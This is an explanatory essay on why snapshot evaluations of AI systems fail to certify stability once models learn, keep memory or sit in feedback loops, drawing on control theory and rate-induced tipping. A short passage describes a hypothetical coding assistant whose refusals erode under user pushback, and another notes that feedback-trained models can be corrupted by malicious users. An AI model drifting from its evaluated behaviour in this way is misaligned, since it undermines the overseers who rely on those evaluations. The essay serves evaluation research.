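# Fixed-snapshot evaluations and the stability of AI systems that adapt quickly

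## What a snapshot test measures and what stability requires

A snapshot evaluation tests an AI system while its weights, memory and surroundings stay fixed. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. In a common form of the test, an evaluator gives the model a set of inputs, alters each one slightly (a reworded question, some noise in an image) and measures how much the outputs change. If they hardly change, people often call the model stable. Mathematicians and engineers use the word more strictly, for systems in which small disturbances stay small or die out over time. A model in use may learn, keep notes on its users, or act on surroundings that react within hours. The question is whether a snapshot evaluation is still evidence of stability under those conditions.

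A snapshot test result is evidence of stability only if we also know a limit on how much the system itself changes and a limit on how strongly its surroundings feed its outputs back to it. Without those limits, the same result is consistent with both a deployment in which errors fade and one in which they keep growing.

### Terms from the study of changing systems

Most of the vocabulary comes from dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a rule, and from control engineering, which applies that mathematics to aircraft, power grids and thermostats. A system is in a closed loop when its outputs affect its later inputs, memory or weights. For example, a model that recommends videos and then trains on the resulting clicks is in a closed loop, while a model that marks a fixed pile of exam scripts is not. An equilibrium is a state the system would stay in if nothing disturbed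 it, such as a heated room being at its thermostat's target temperature. The timescale of a process is how long it typically takes to change appreciably. For the room, this might be the half hour it takes to warm up again after someone opens a window.

Near an equilibrium, many systems are almost linear, so doubling a disturbance roughly doubles the response. Numbers called eigenvalues then describe how a disturbance grows or decays along each of the system's natural directions. In a system that moves in rounds, the disturbance decays along a direction if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. In a system that moves continuously, it decays if the eigenvalue is negative or, when the eigenvalue is complex, has a negative real part.

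Adaptation complicates this because the eigenvalues shift while the disturbance is still under way. Analysts often respond by studying the frozen system, an imaginary system in which all adaptation stops at one instant and everything else keeps running. The counterpart in testing is quasi-static evaluation, a series of snapshot evaluations at successive settings, based on the assumption that the system settles before each next change. A developer who reruns one test suite on every new release is doing quasi-static evaluation, whether or not anyone has checked that assumption. Certifying a property means establishing it for a stated range of conditions and a stated time, by proof or by evidence with known limits.

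### Three claims under one word

"Stable" can mean that an AI system's outputs change little when its inputs change little (low sensitivity), that the system returns to normal after a disturbance (recovery), or that its behaviour stays acceptable over a long deployment. A snapshot evaluation measures sensitivity directly. It doesn't follow the system over time to see whether a disturbance fades or grows, so any conclusion about recovery needs a further argument.

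*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) similarly separates robustness and sensitivity from what it calls AI dynamics stability, based on whether a system has internal memory. Evaluators can examine a system without memory under static conditions, but for a system with memory they also have to examine behaviour over time. The paper's definition of stability, inspired by the work of Aleksandr Lyapunov, measures how much the statistical relation between inputs and outputs changes from one step to the next.

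A step-by-step measure of this kind is useful for assessing recovery but less useful for assessing long-run acceptability. If an output's average rises by 1, then by a half, then by a third, and so on, the change at each step shrinks towards zero, but the total change has no upper limit. An evaluator who compared each version only with the previous one would see the system settling down, even though it was drifting further and further from the version that originally passed.

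A system's behaviour can also become unacceptable without any disturbance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot sometimes refuses a request that looks like hacking, and the user objects that the work is legitimate, which it usually is. Over thousands of such exchanges, CodeBot gradually becomes less likely to refuse. Its equilibrium has moved without any attack, so a test of whether it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance would measure the wrong thing.

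### A model that damps errors in a loop that amplifies them

Even a system with a single variable can show the difference between low sensitivity and recovery. Suppose a model forecasts next week's demand for a product from last week's sales and passes on 0.8 of any error in its input. If the sales figure is 10 units too high, the forecast is 8 units too high. The model damps errors every time anyone runs a snapshot evaluation.

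Now let customers see the forecast. They take high predicted demand as a sign of coming shortages and stock up, so that each surplus unit in the forecast adds 1.5 units to the sales that follow. The 8 surplus units become 12, which enter the model as next week's input. The loop multiplier, the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one trip round a closed loop, is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If *e₀* is the starting error, the error after *n* rounds is

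*eₙ* = (0.8 × 1.5)ⁿ *e₀* = 1.2ⁿ *e₀*.

After ten rounds 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2, so the original 10 units have become about 62. Everything depends on a number that the snapshot evaluation never touches:

| Share of the forecast error that customers return | Loop multiplier | Error after ten rounds, starting from 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 6.6 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 10 |
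| 1.5 | 1.2 | 62 |

The test result is the same in every row. It becomes evidence of recovery once someone can show that customers return less than 1.25 times the forecast error. If the model multiplies the error by at most *A* in each round, the surroundings multiply it by at most *B*, and *A* × *B* is below 1, then the error after *n* rounds is at most (*AB*)ⁿ times its starting size, even when both factors vary from week to week. Control engineers call the general version of this argument the small-gain theorem. A larger *A* requires a smaller *B*, so if retraining might raise the model's factor from 0.8 to 0.9, the limit on what customers can safely return falls from 1.25 to about 1.11.

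The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds" for models that learn in use. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and too large a departure would trigger a new evaluation. This rule would limit how much the system itself changes, but it would not help with the forecaster, whose errors grow sixfold even though it does not drift at all.

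Recovery does not guarantee acceptable behaviour either. With a loop multiplier of 0.96, the loop is stable and every single error eventually dies out. But if the sales records add one new unit of error each week, the total climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 units, and the shop may still find the forecasts useless. A snapshot evaluation can also raise a false alarm. A model that passes on 1.2 times its input error looks dangerous, but if customers feed back only half of the forecast error, the multiplier is 0.6 and disturbances vanish within a few weeks. The linear rule holds only while deviations are small, so even real growth may be harmless if it levels off early, for example because customers run out of cupboard space.

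Testing the whole loop instead of the model alone measures the missing factor, but only for situations that come up during the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) points out that a system under closed-loop evaluation helps generate its own test data, so the data contain nothing about states the system never enters. In the paper's case study, 17 of 72 combinations of operating regime and component failed the first check for inclusion, which left the evaluation's coverage partial. The paper recommends that evaluators visibly distinguish "not evaluated" from "evaluated with no signal". In the forecasting example, a trial during a quiet month in which the model never predicts high demand would leave the factor of 1.5 unmeasured, and readers could easily mistake its report for a clean result.

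### What changes in AI systems in use, and how fast

Whether this matters for a given product depends on what can change in it between tests. In the AI systems in use in late 2026, four things change.

The fastest is the context, the text a language model uses to produce its next words. Each reply joins the context for the following one, so an ordinary chat is already a closed loop with a timescale of seconds to minutes. The loops have become longer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 accept a million tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word), and software can compact a long history so that work continues past the limit. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a service for building agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. Sessions in this service persist from one turn to the next, and since October an agent can schedule its own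 follow-up work in the same session. An early mistake can therefore remain in the context for days, where it once disappeared when the user closed the chat.

Stored memory carries information from one conversation to another. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics during a chat and that the next conversation can already draw on them. An older version, which a small number of organisations still use, refreshes its summary every 24 hours. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, and deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a comparable feature, and *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, June 2026) reported that it had begun to revise stored memories as time passes. A test on a fresh account therefore examines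 a different system from the one a person has after six months of use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls an agent "an unstable test article" because accumulated state can make it act differently under identical conditions, so that trials are no longer repeatable.

The weights change much more slowly, and mostly not through use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with learning confined to separate phases between releases. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model in a chat has no effect on its weights, and that what looks like learning about the user is a lookup in a separate database. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) describes the experience that models gather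 in deployment as "entirely unexploited" under the prevailing approach. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also states that learning largely stops at deployment.

One reason deployed models usually keep fixed weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old knowledge as it learns something new. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. To address forgetting, Ye and colleagues propose extracting lessons from a model's interactions with users and then training them into the weights, and *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) offers continual learning as a service for deployed agents. A forum post, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, argues that such methods may be closer to working at scale than people assume, which would undercut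 safety research that assumes frozen weights. The clearest commercial exception so far is Cursor's coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can retrain the model on user responses and release a new version as often as every five hours.

An AI product can change within weeks even when each model behind it has frozen weights. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose a "snapshot", which OpenAI's *Chat Latest* defines as a locked version whose performance and behaviour remain consistent. (Here the word covers only the model; a snapshot evaluation also holds memory and surroundings fixed.) They can also choose an alias that always leads to the model currently in ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed that alias to a new model or reissued it nine times between 10 February and 24 November 2026, at intervals of 13 to 62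 days. The software around a model can also change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its GPT-6 models received images and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

Users and data also change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists three ways this happens: the data a system meets in operation drift away from the test data, people alter their habits in response to the system, and agents change the conditions that later produce the evidence about them. These changes happen on different timescales. Composer's users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour, while a company may need months to reorganise its work around a new tool. The factor of 1.5 in the forecasting example represents these reactions, and locking the model's version does not stop them.

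A developer who tests every new release can therefore track changes in the weights fairly well, since the weights stay fixed for weeks at a time. But these tests miss most of what happens in the faster loops. The shortest interval between two versions of the ChatGPT alias was 13 days, and in that time a regular user can hold dozens of conversations, each starting from a memory that the previous ones have altered.

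## A linear system that is stable at every instant and still unstable

The snapshot evaluation of the forecasting model went wrong because it left out the customers. An evaluator could instead measure the whole loop, customers included, at every moment. These measurements are enough to establish stability when the system has one variable, but not when it has two. With one variable, if a deviation *x* changes at the rate *a*(*t*)*x* and *a*(*t*) stays below some fixed negative number, the deviation dies out however *a* varies. A system with two variables can have the same negative eigenvalues at every instant, so that it would be stable if frozen at any of them, while its actual deviations grow exponentially.

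R. E. Vinograd published an example of such a system in 1952. In *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, Josić and Rosenbaum remark that these examples look miraculous at first because most accounts never explain where the coefficients come from. They explain Vinograd's system as an ordinary stable system that rotates.

### A stable system on a turntable

Start with a constant system in which two deviations from equilibrium, *x₁* and *x₂*, change at the rates

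*x₁*′ = −10*x₁* + 12*x₂*,  *x₂*′ = −*x₂*.

The coefficients form a matrix *B* with rows (−10, 12) and (0, −1). Its eigenvalues are −10 and −1, so every deviation eventually decays. The system can be drawn as a field of arrows on a plane, where the arrow at each point (*x₁*, *x₂*) shows which way the system would move from there. Vinograd's system rotates this field around the origin at a constant angular velocity *w*, in radians per unit time (negative for clockwise). The rotation does not change the eigenvalues, so the system frozen at any instant still has eigenvalues −10 and −1. The equilibrium also stays at zero, so this failure is different from that of a system whose equilibrium moves away too fast to follow.

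To find the true growth rates, Josić and Rosenbaum watch the point from a turntable that rotates with the arrows. Seen from there, the arrows stand still, but the point acquires an extra apparent motion in the direction opposite to the turntable's. If *y₁* and *y₂* are the coordinates on the turntable, the equations become

*y₁*′ = −10*y₁* + (12 + *w*)*y₂*,  *y₂*′ = −*w* *y₁* − *y₂*.

These coefficients are constant, so ordinary eigenvalues now give the right answer. And since rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin, a deviation that grows on the turntable grows in the original system too. The growth rates *λ* solve

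*λ*² + 11*λ* + (*w*² + 12*w* + 10) = 0.

At *w* = −6 the bracket equals 36 − 72 + 10 = −26, and the solutions are 2 and −13. A full turn at this speed takes about 1.05 time units, during which a deviation along the growing direction becomes about eight times as large.

The two solutions always add up to −11, so one of them can be positive only if their product, the expression in brackets, is negative. This happens when *w* is between −6 − √26 and −6 + √26, which means clockwise rotation at between 0.90 and 11.10 radians per unit time.

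| Angular velocity *w* | Frozen eigenvalues | Larger true growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1, −10 | −5.5 |
| 0 | −1, −10 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1, −10 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −1, −10 | +0.09 |
| −3 | −1, −10 | +1.37 |
| −6 | −1, −10 | +2 |
| −11 | −1, −10 | +0.09 |
| −12 | −1, −10 | −1 |
| −15 | −1, −10 | −5.5 |

Slow clockwise rotation is safe, and so is any anticlockwise rotation. Very fast rotation is safer than none, because the deviation then responds only to the average of the rotating matrix and decays at the rate 5.5. The ends of the dangerous range multiply to 10, which is also the product of the two frozen decay rates. Josić and Rosenbaum's general formula implies that these products are equal in every rotating system of two variables with real eigenvalues that has a dangerous range. The range therefore contains the geometric mean of the frozen decay rates, here about 3.2, so the dangerous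 speeds are comparable to the rate of recovery.

### Why the deviation grows

Even without rotation, some deviations in this system grow before they shrink. A point in the direction (1, 2), about 63 degrees above the horizontal axis, at first moves away from the origin at the rate 2 and turns clockwise at 6 radians per unit time. It moves outwards because the term 12*x₂* pushes *x₁* up faster than *x₂* falls. Growth is possible only in a sector between about 42 and 85 degrees, and in the opposite sector. The point soon leaves this sector and lines up at about 37 degrees, where it decays at the rate 1. The deviation peaks after about 0.2 time units, at no more than 1.23 times its starting size. A temporary rise like this, in a system whose eigenvalues imply eventual decay, is called transient growth.

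Clockwise rotation at 6 radians per unit time turns the growth sector at exactly the speed at which the point swings. The point never leaves the sector, so the brief 23% rise becomes unbounded growth. If the sector rotates too slowly, the point moves out ahead of it. If it rotates too fast, it overtakes the point, and if it rotates the other way, the point leaves it immediately.

Only some stable systems have a growth sector. Josić and Rosenbaum show that transient growth occurs only if sin *δ* < (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the ratio of the slower decay rate to the faster one and *δ* is the angle between the two natural directions. In Vinograd's system the directions are 37 degrees apart. If they were between about 55 and 90 degrees apart, with the same decay rates, no speed of rotation could destabilise the system.

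A single number shows whether a growth sector exists. The symmetric part of a matrix is the average of the matrix and its mirror image across the diagonal; for *B* it has rows (−10, 6) and (6, −1), and its eigenvalues are 2 and −13. The larger of these is the fastest rate at which any deviation can grow at any moment. Rotation leaves it unchanged, so

|*x*(*t*)| ≤ e^(2*t*) |*x*(0)|

at every speed, constant or not. At *w* = −6 the system reaches this limit, because the equations on the turntable then have exactly the symmetric part as their matrix.

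If the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part stays below a fixed negative number, the system is stable whatever path the changes take. A positive value doesn't settle whether the system is stable, since the eigenvalue is 2 in every row of the table, stable or unstable. *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems* (Vrabel, 2019) shows that a system that repeats itself is stable if the eigenvalue's average over one cycle is negative. In one of the paper's examples, this eigenvalue varies between −13 and 2 but averages −3.45, so the system is stable. The average depends on how one measures the size of deviations. When Vrabel adds up their absolute values instead of using ordinary distance, the corresponding bound for the same system averages only −0.73.

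A second well-known example, from Markus and Yamabe's *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems* (1960), has complex eigenvalues. They were looking for conditions under which every path of a nonlinear system leads to its equilibrium, and they gave the example as a caution about relying on eigenvalues. Its frozen eigenvalues have real part −1/4 at all times, yet one solution grows as e^(*t*/2). Vrabel replaces one of its coefficients, 1.5, with a parameter *β*. The frozen eigenvalues have negative real parts for every *β* between 0 and 2, but the system becomes unstable as soon as *β* passes 1. The frozen real part is −0.5 at that point, so someone who watched only the frozen eigenvalues would think the system was far from instability.

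### How slow is slow enough

The safe range of slow rotation is a case of a general theorem, which control engineers developed from the 1960s onwards, largely because adaptive controllers retune themselves while they run. Take a system *x*′ = *A*(*t*)*x* that meets these conditions:

1. The matrices are bounded: ‖*A*(*t*)‖, the largest factor by which *A*(*t*) stretches any vector, never exceeds some number *L*.
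2. The frozen eigenvalues lie uniformly in the left half-plane: their real parts never rise above −*κ*, for one fixed positive *κ*.
3. The rate of change ‖*A*′(*t*)‖ stays below a limit that depends on *L* and on how the frozen systems decay.

Every deviation decays exponentially if the system meets the conditions on size, eigenvalues and rate of change. Vinograd's system meets the first two at every speed of rotation, so only the third separates its safe slow rotations from the dangerous ones.

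The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of the deviation's size that must keep falling. For a stable frozen matrix, there is always a matrix *P* for which *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* falls at the rate |*x*|². When *A* changes, *P* changes too, which adds a term *x*ᵀ*P*′*x* to the rate. *V* keeps falling as long as ‖*P*′‖ stays below 1, because the extra term is then smaller than |*x*|².

How much speed this allows depends on how much an analyst knows. Liberzon and Shim, in *Stability of linear systems with slow and fast time variation and switching*, use a limit computed from *L* and from two constants that describe how fast the frozen systems decay and how much they can amplify a disturbance on the way. Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, derive a sharper one from similar constants. *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action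 potentials* (2024), a paper on models of neurons, keeps *P*′ itself in the condition. Applied to Vinograd's matrix, these give very different safe speeds:

| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed stable for rotation slower than |
|---|---|
| Liberzon and Shim's general constants | 0.0004 |
| Hill and Ilchmann's general constants | 0.078 |
| The matrix *P* computed for this system | 0.90097 |
| Exact answer | 0.90098 |

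The most general bound is more than two thousand times too strict for Vinograd's system because it has to hold for every system with the same few constants, including much worse ones. An analyst who knows the matrix exactly can remove most of this excess strictness, but for a complicated system under test, rough constants may be all that anyone has. Failing such a bound is therefore weak evidence of danger, although passing it proves that the linear model is stable.

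Later versions of the theorem limit the change only on average. In the version that Liberzon and Shim use, the total variation of *A*, meaning its gradual change plus the size of every jump, may grow by at most *μ* per unit time, with a fixed allowance on top. Large jumps are acceptable if they are rare enough, which suits a system whose parameters stay fixed between releases. A counterpart for systems that move in steps dates to Kreisselmeier's work in 1986. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) uses it to prove stability for a controller that learns. In that proof, the total change may grow only as fast as the square root of the elapsed time, so the learning has to slow down.

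Liu (2021), in *Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics*, also allows periods when the frozen system is unstable. His condition limits the long-run average of a weighted sum of frozen instability, external perturbation and variation. He applies it to a system whose frozen eigenvalues reach a real part of +0.1 in every cycle, and the system passes narrowly, with 1.47 against a limit of 1.50. Averaging the symmetric part over a cycle shows that deviations decay at a rate of at least 0.87, so the narrow margin is due more to the method than to the system. Liu notes that the constants in his condition may be too pessimistic.

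### Change that stabilises

Frozen eigenvalues can also make a stable system look unstable. In an example by M.-Y. Wu, which Josić and Rosenbaum rewrite in rotating form, the frozen eigenvalues are always 2 and −13, so each frozen system is unstable. The matrix again rotates at *w* = −6, and in coordinates that rotate with it, the true growth rates are −1 and −10. These are Vinograd's numbers with the frozen and true values exchanged. Deviations grow along one direction and shrink quickly along the direction at right angles to it, and the rotation moves each deviation out of the growing direction before it gains much. For this matrix, any rotation faster than √26, about 5.1 radians per unit time, makes the system stable, in either direction.

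LTH's *Linear Systems, 2019* (2019), lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, describes an upside-down pendulum that becomes stable if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. If the pivot moves by a tenth of the pendulum's length, its acceleration must exceed roughly 15 times gravity. The pendulum would not settle upright if the pivot's acceleration were frozen at any instant. It would topple faster than an ordinary upside-down pendulum if frozen during one half of the cycle, and swing back and forth without settling if frozen during the other.

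Rotation cannot stabilize every system, however. The Abel–Jacobi–Liouville formula, given in the LTH slides, shows that the area of a small patch of starting points grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the frozen eigenvalues. In both Vinograd's and Wu's systems, that sum is −11, as is the sum of the true growth rates. If the sum of the frozen eigenvalues stays above a fixed positive number, the patch expands and some deviation must grow no matter how else the system changes, so a series of snapshots does prove instability in that case.

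Large systems can gain stability from random change too. The ecologist Robert May showed that a large system with random interactions becomes unstable once its complexity *R*, which combines the number and strength of the connections, exceeds 1. Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026), in *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, let the connections fluctuate independently, with a typical time *τ* for a connection to lose its earlier value. They measure *τ* in units of the time that an isolated component needs to recover. The system then remains stable up to the smallest *R* that solves

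*J*′₂τ(2*τR*) = 0,

where *J*₂τ is a Bessel function, a standard wave-like function, and the prime marks its slope. At *τ* = 5 this threshold is about 1.18, and at *τ* = 1 about 1.53. It falls back to May's 1 as the fluctuations become very slow. Simulations of a simple network of neurons matched the formula.

In this model faster variation always helps, which seems to contradict Vinograd. Ferraro and colleagues explain that random fluctuations keep reshuffling the unstable directions, so a deviation cannot keep growing along any of them, whereas Vinograd's rotation keeps one growing direction aligned with the deviation. Ferraro and colleagues assume that the connections fluctuate independently of the disturbance. A system that adapts in response to its own errors breaks that assumption, so its designers cannot rely on the stabilising effect without checking.

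### Growth rates for systems that change

Because frozen eigenvalues can mislead in both directions, mathematicians use other measures of long-run growth. For a system that repeats exactly with period *T*, these are the Floquet exponents. To find them, one starts a separate run from a unit deviation in each variable, follows each run for one period, and makes the results the columns of a matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called the characteristic multipliers, are the factors by which deviations change per period. Dividing their logarithms by *T* gives the exponents, and the system is stable if their real parts are all negative. Over one full turn of Vinograd's system at *w* = −6, the multipliers are about 8.1 and about one millionth, which correspond to growth rates of 2 and −13.

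The method needs either the equations over a whole period or one clean run for each variable, which is demanding when there are many variables. Vrabel describes the exponents as hard to determine in general, so he looks for bounds that need only the entries of the matrix. The method doesn't apply when the system never repeats, as when a model keeps learning from new data.

Lyapunov exponents do not require repetition. The largest one is the long-run average

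lim (1/*t*) ln(|*x*(*t*)| / |*x*(0)|) as *t* → ∞,

where *x* is a small deviation from the path that the system actually takes. In a periodic linear system it equals the largest real part of the Floquet exponents. Estimating it requires a long record, together with equations for small deviations or a second copy of the system that starts slightly differently and undergoes the same changes. Ferraro and colleagues use twin copies of this kind for a model of an ecological community. Both copies experience identical fluctuations from different starting points, and the community counts as stable if the distance between them shrinks to zero.

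A Lyapunov exponent is an infinite-time average, so it can be a poor guide to a finite test. The constant system *B* has a largest exponent of −1, yet its disturbances can grow by 23% before they decay. A short test can also mislead about long-term behavior. In Vinograd's system at *w* = −6, suppose a deviation starts almost entirely along the shrinking direction, with a part one hundredth as large along the growing one. After 0.37 time units it has fallen to about 2% of its original size, and a tester who stopped there would report a quick recovery. By 2.3 time units it is back at its original size and still growing. Lyapunov exponents also describe only the path the system took, so a different history of changes can have different exponents.

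When a system changes in discrete updates, its stability can depend as much on the order of the updates as on the updates themselves. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation by one of two matrices, one with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice in a row reduces every deviation to zero. But alternating between them multiplies a suitable deviation by 4 every two steps. The same could happen when a product switches back and forth between two software versions that each pass a recovery test on their own.

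The joint spectral radius measures the fastest growth per step over all possible orders of updates. Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced it in the early 1960s. For each number of steps *k*, one finds the most that any product of *k* matrices from the set can stretch a deviation, and takes the *k*-th root. The joint spectral radius is the limit of this root as *k* grows. If it is below 1, deviations die out under every order of updates. For the two matrices above, it is exactly 2. *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (2025) extends the idea to a class of nonlinear updates, where a value below 1 also implies stability.

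Computing the joint spectral radius requires the complete set of possible updates, and even then may be impossible. For a single matrix, a computer can quickly check whether the ordinary spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) is at most 1. *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) notes that the same question about the joint spectral radius is undecidable with just two matrices, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. When *Polynomial Norms* (2017) appeared, it was not known whether an algorithm could always decide if the value is strictly below 1. In practice, however, the exact value can often be found. *Invariant polytopes of linear operators with applications to regularity of wavelets* (2015) describes an algorithm that finds it for the vast majority of matrix sets with up to 20 variables.

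The worst case may also be irrelevant. If a coin toss determines which of the two matrices above applies at each step, the same one soon comes up twice in a row and the deviation drops to zero, even though the joint spectral radius is 2. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025) therefore proposes a growth rate for updates drawn from a known probability distribution. This rate is more realistic if the distribution is right and no one can choose the order of the updates.

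When the matrices are unknown, observations can partly replace them. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) derives a stability guarantee from a finite, random set of snapshots of a system's path. Each snapshot records how the state moved, which a test of a system held still cannot show. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and for a given number of snapshots, higher confidence means a weaker guarantee. Methods of this type often look for one quadratic measure of size that shrinks under every update. Some stable systems have no such measure, so *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) uses more flexible polynomial measures, which let the analysis recognise more of these systems as stable.

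## A stable state that moves too fast to follow

In Vinograd's system, the equilibrium stayed at zero while the dynamics around it rotated. In many systems, the equilibrium moves because outside conditions change. Rate-induced tipping happens when the equilibrium moves faster than the system can follow. If conditions stopped changing at any moment, the system would have a stable equilibrium to settle at. Because they keep changing, the system falls behind and ends up somewhere else.

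*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by changing a setting too quickly from tipping caused by random noise and from tipping at a bifurcation, a critical setting at which the equilibrium disappears or becomes unstable. In a quasi-static evaluation, the evaluator lets the system settle before each change. This can reveal a bifurcation if the evaluator tests settings close enough to it, but it can't reveal a critical rate, the rate of change above which the system tips.

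### An equilibrium with a speed limit

The standard example has one state variable *x* and one outside input *p*:

*x*′ = (*x* + *p*)² − 1.

For any fixed *p* there is a stable equilibrium at *x* = −*p* − 1 and an unstable one at *x* = −*p* + 1. States below the unstable equilibrium return to the stable one and make up its basin of attraction, while states above it go to infinity. Whatever the value of *p*, the edge of the basin is 2 units from the stable equilibrium, and small deviations from that equilibrium decay at rate 2.

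Now let *p* rise at a steady rate *r*, so that both equilibria move down at that speed. As with the turntable, it helps to move along with them. With *y* = *x* + *p*, the equation becomes

*y*′ = *y*² − 1 + *r*.

If *r* is below 1, the system can settle at *y* = −√(1 − *r*), where it trails the moving equilibrium by a constant distance, the tracking lag. Small deviations from this position decay at the rate 2√(1 − *r*). If *r* is above 1, the right-hand side is positive for every *y*, so *y* rises from any starting point and the system cannot keep up with the moving equilibrium.

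| Rate *r* | Frozen recovery rate | Tracking lag | Recovery rate while moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| above 1 | 2 | grows without limit | none |

The limit exists because the pull towards the equilibrium weakens near the edge of the basin. At a distance *d* from the frozen equilibrium, the system moves back at speed *d*(2 − *d*), which is never more than 1. Suppose an evaluator measured the recovery rate of 2 near the equilibrium, knew the edge was 2 units away, and assumed that the pull grows in proportion to distance. They would estimate a critical rate of 2 × 2 = 4, four times the true value of 1. Ashwin and colleagues point out this overestimate.

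Movement below the critical rate also makes the system more fragile. At *r* = 0.75, a sudden push of just over 1 unit keeps it from recovering, while the frozen system would recover from a push of 1.9. Just above the critical rate, failure can take a long time to show. At *r* = 1.01, a system that starts at the stable equilibrium takes about 30 time units to diverge to infinity, which is 60 times its frozen recovery time.

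A fast change can be harmless if it ends soon enough. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) studies the same equation with an input that rises from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve. Without noise, the system tips only if the input's peak speed exceeds 3. For curves of this shape with a total rise *L*, the critical peak speed works out to *L*/(*L* − 2), which is 2 for a rise of 4 and 1.25 for a rise of 10. If the total rise is less than 2, the system does not tip at any speed.

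### A learner behind a drifting target

The same thing can happen to a system that moves in steps. Suppose a model updates once a day towards a target that depends on its users, and 0.9 of its error remains after each update. If the target moves 0.05 a day in one direction, the error follows

*eₙ₊₁* = 0.9*eₙ* + 0.05,

and approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. Suppose also that the model recovers only from errors below 0.4, perhaps because users stop giving useful feedback when its answers get worse than that. Starting from no error, it passes 0.4 on the sixteenth day and is lost.

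The model would pass a snapshot evaluation on any of the first fifteen days. When the target is held still, each update removes a tenth of the error, and one day's movement of 0.05 is far inside the recoverable range. The highest safe speed for the target is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a day. Updating twice a day would also prevent the failure, since the lag would settle at about 0.26.

Ashwin and colleagues analyse a continuous version of this example, with linear recovery inside a fixed "tipping radius" *R*. When deviations decay at rate *β* and the equilibrium never moves faster than *v*, the system keeps up if *v*/*β* < *R*. With several variables, the condition becomes *cv*/*β* < *R*, where *c* allows for transient growth.

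The speed *v* measures how fast the equilibrium moves, not how fast the input changes. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, stress that a system can tip even when the input changes much more slowly than the system recovers, if a small change in the input moves the equilibrium a long way. So when a model keeps learning, slow drift in the data is reassuring only if someone knows how far that drift moves the best answer.

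A system can lag far behind its equilibrium without tipping. In *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021) give the example *x*′ = −(*x* − e^(*rt*)). Its equilibrium accelerates away, and the lag grows without limit for every positive *r*. Yet all solutions converge to a single path, and there is no rate at which the behaviour changes abruptly. They propose using the term "tipping" only when the path the system was following stops attracting nearby ones. A forecaster with an ever-growing lag would still be useless, but no critical rate would separate good deployments from bad ones.

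### Conditions that rule tipping out

A general result, similar to the slow-variation theorem for linear systems, guarantees that a system follows a stable equilibrium if the input changes slowly enough. Other conditions guarantee this however fast the input changes. The best known is forward basin stability, which requires every earlier position of the equilibrium to lie inside its present basin of attraction. In the standard example, this holds when the input's total rise is less than 2.

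*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) proves that, in one dimension, forward basin stability rules out tipping to another state for inputs that eventually settle. On a line, a system that starts at the equilibrium stays within the stretch the equilibrium has already covered. If that whole stretch is inside the present basin, the system always moves towards the equilibrium.

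With two or more variables, a state can be inside the basin of an equilibrium and still move away from that equilibrium at first. In *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, Kiers and Jones (2018) construct a system with two stable equilibria, one inside each loop of a figure eight. The figure eight slides sideways by 0.65 in total. Each equilibrium is about 0.71 from the crossing point in the middle, so every earlier position of the right-hand equilibrium is still inside its loop. The system follows this equilibrium when the rate parameter is 1 but diverges to infinity when the parameter is 5.

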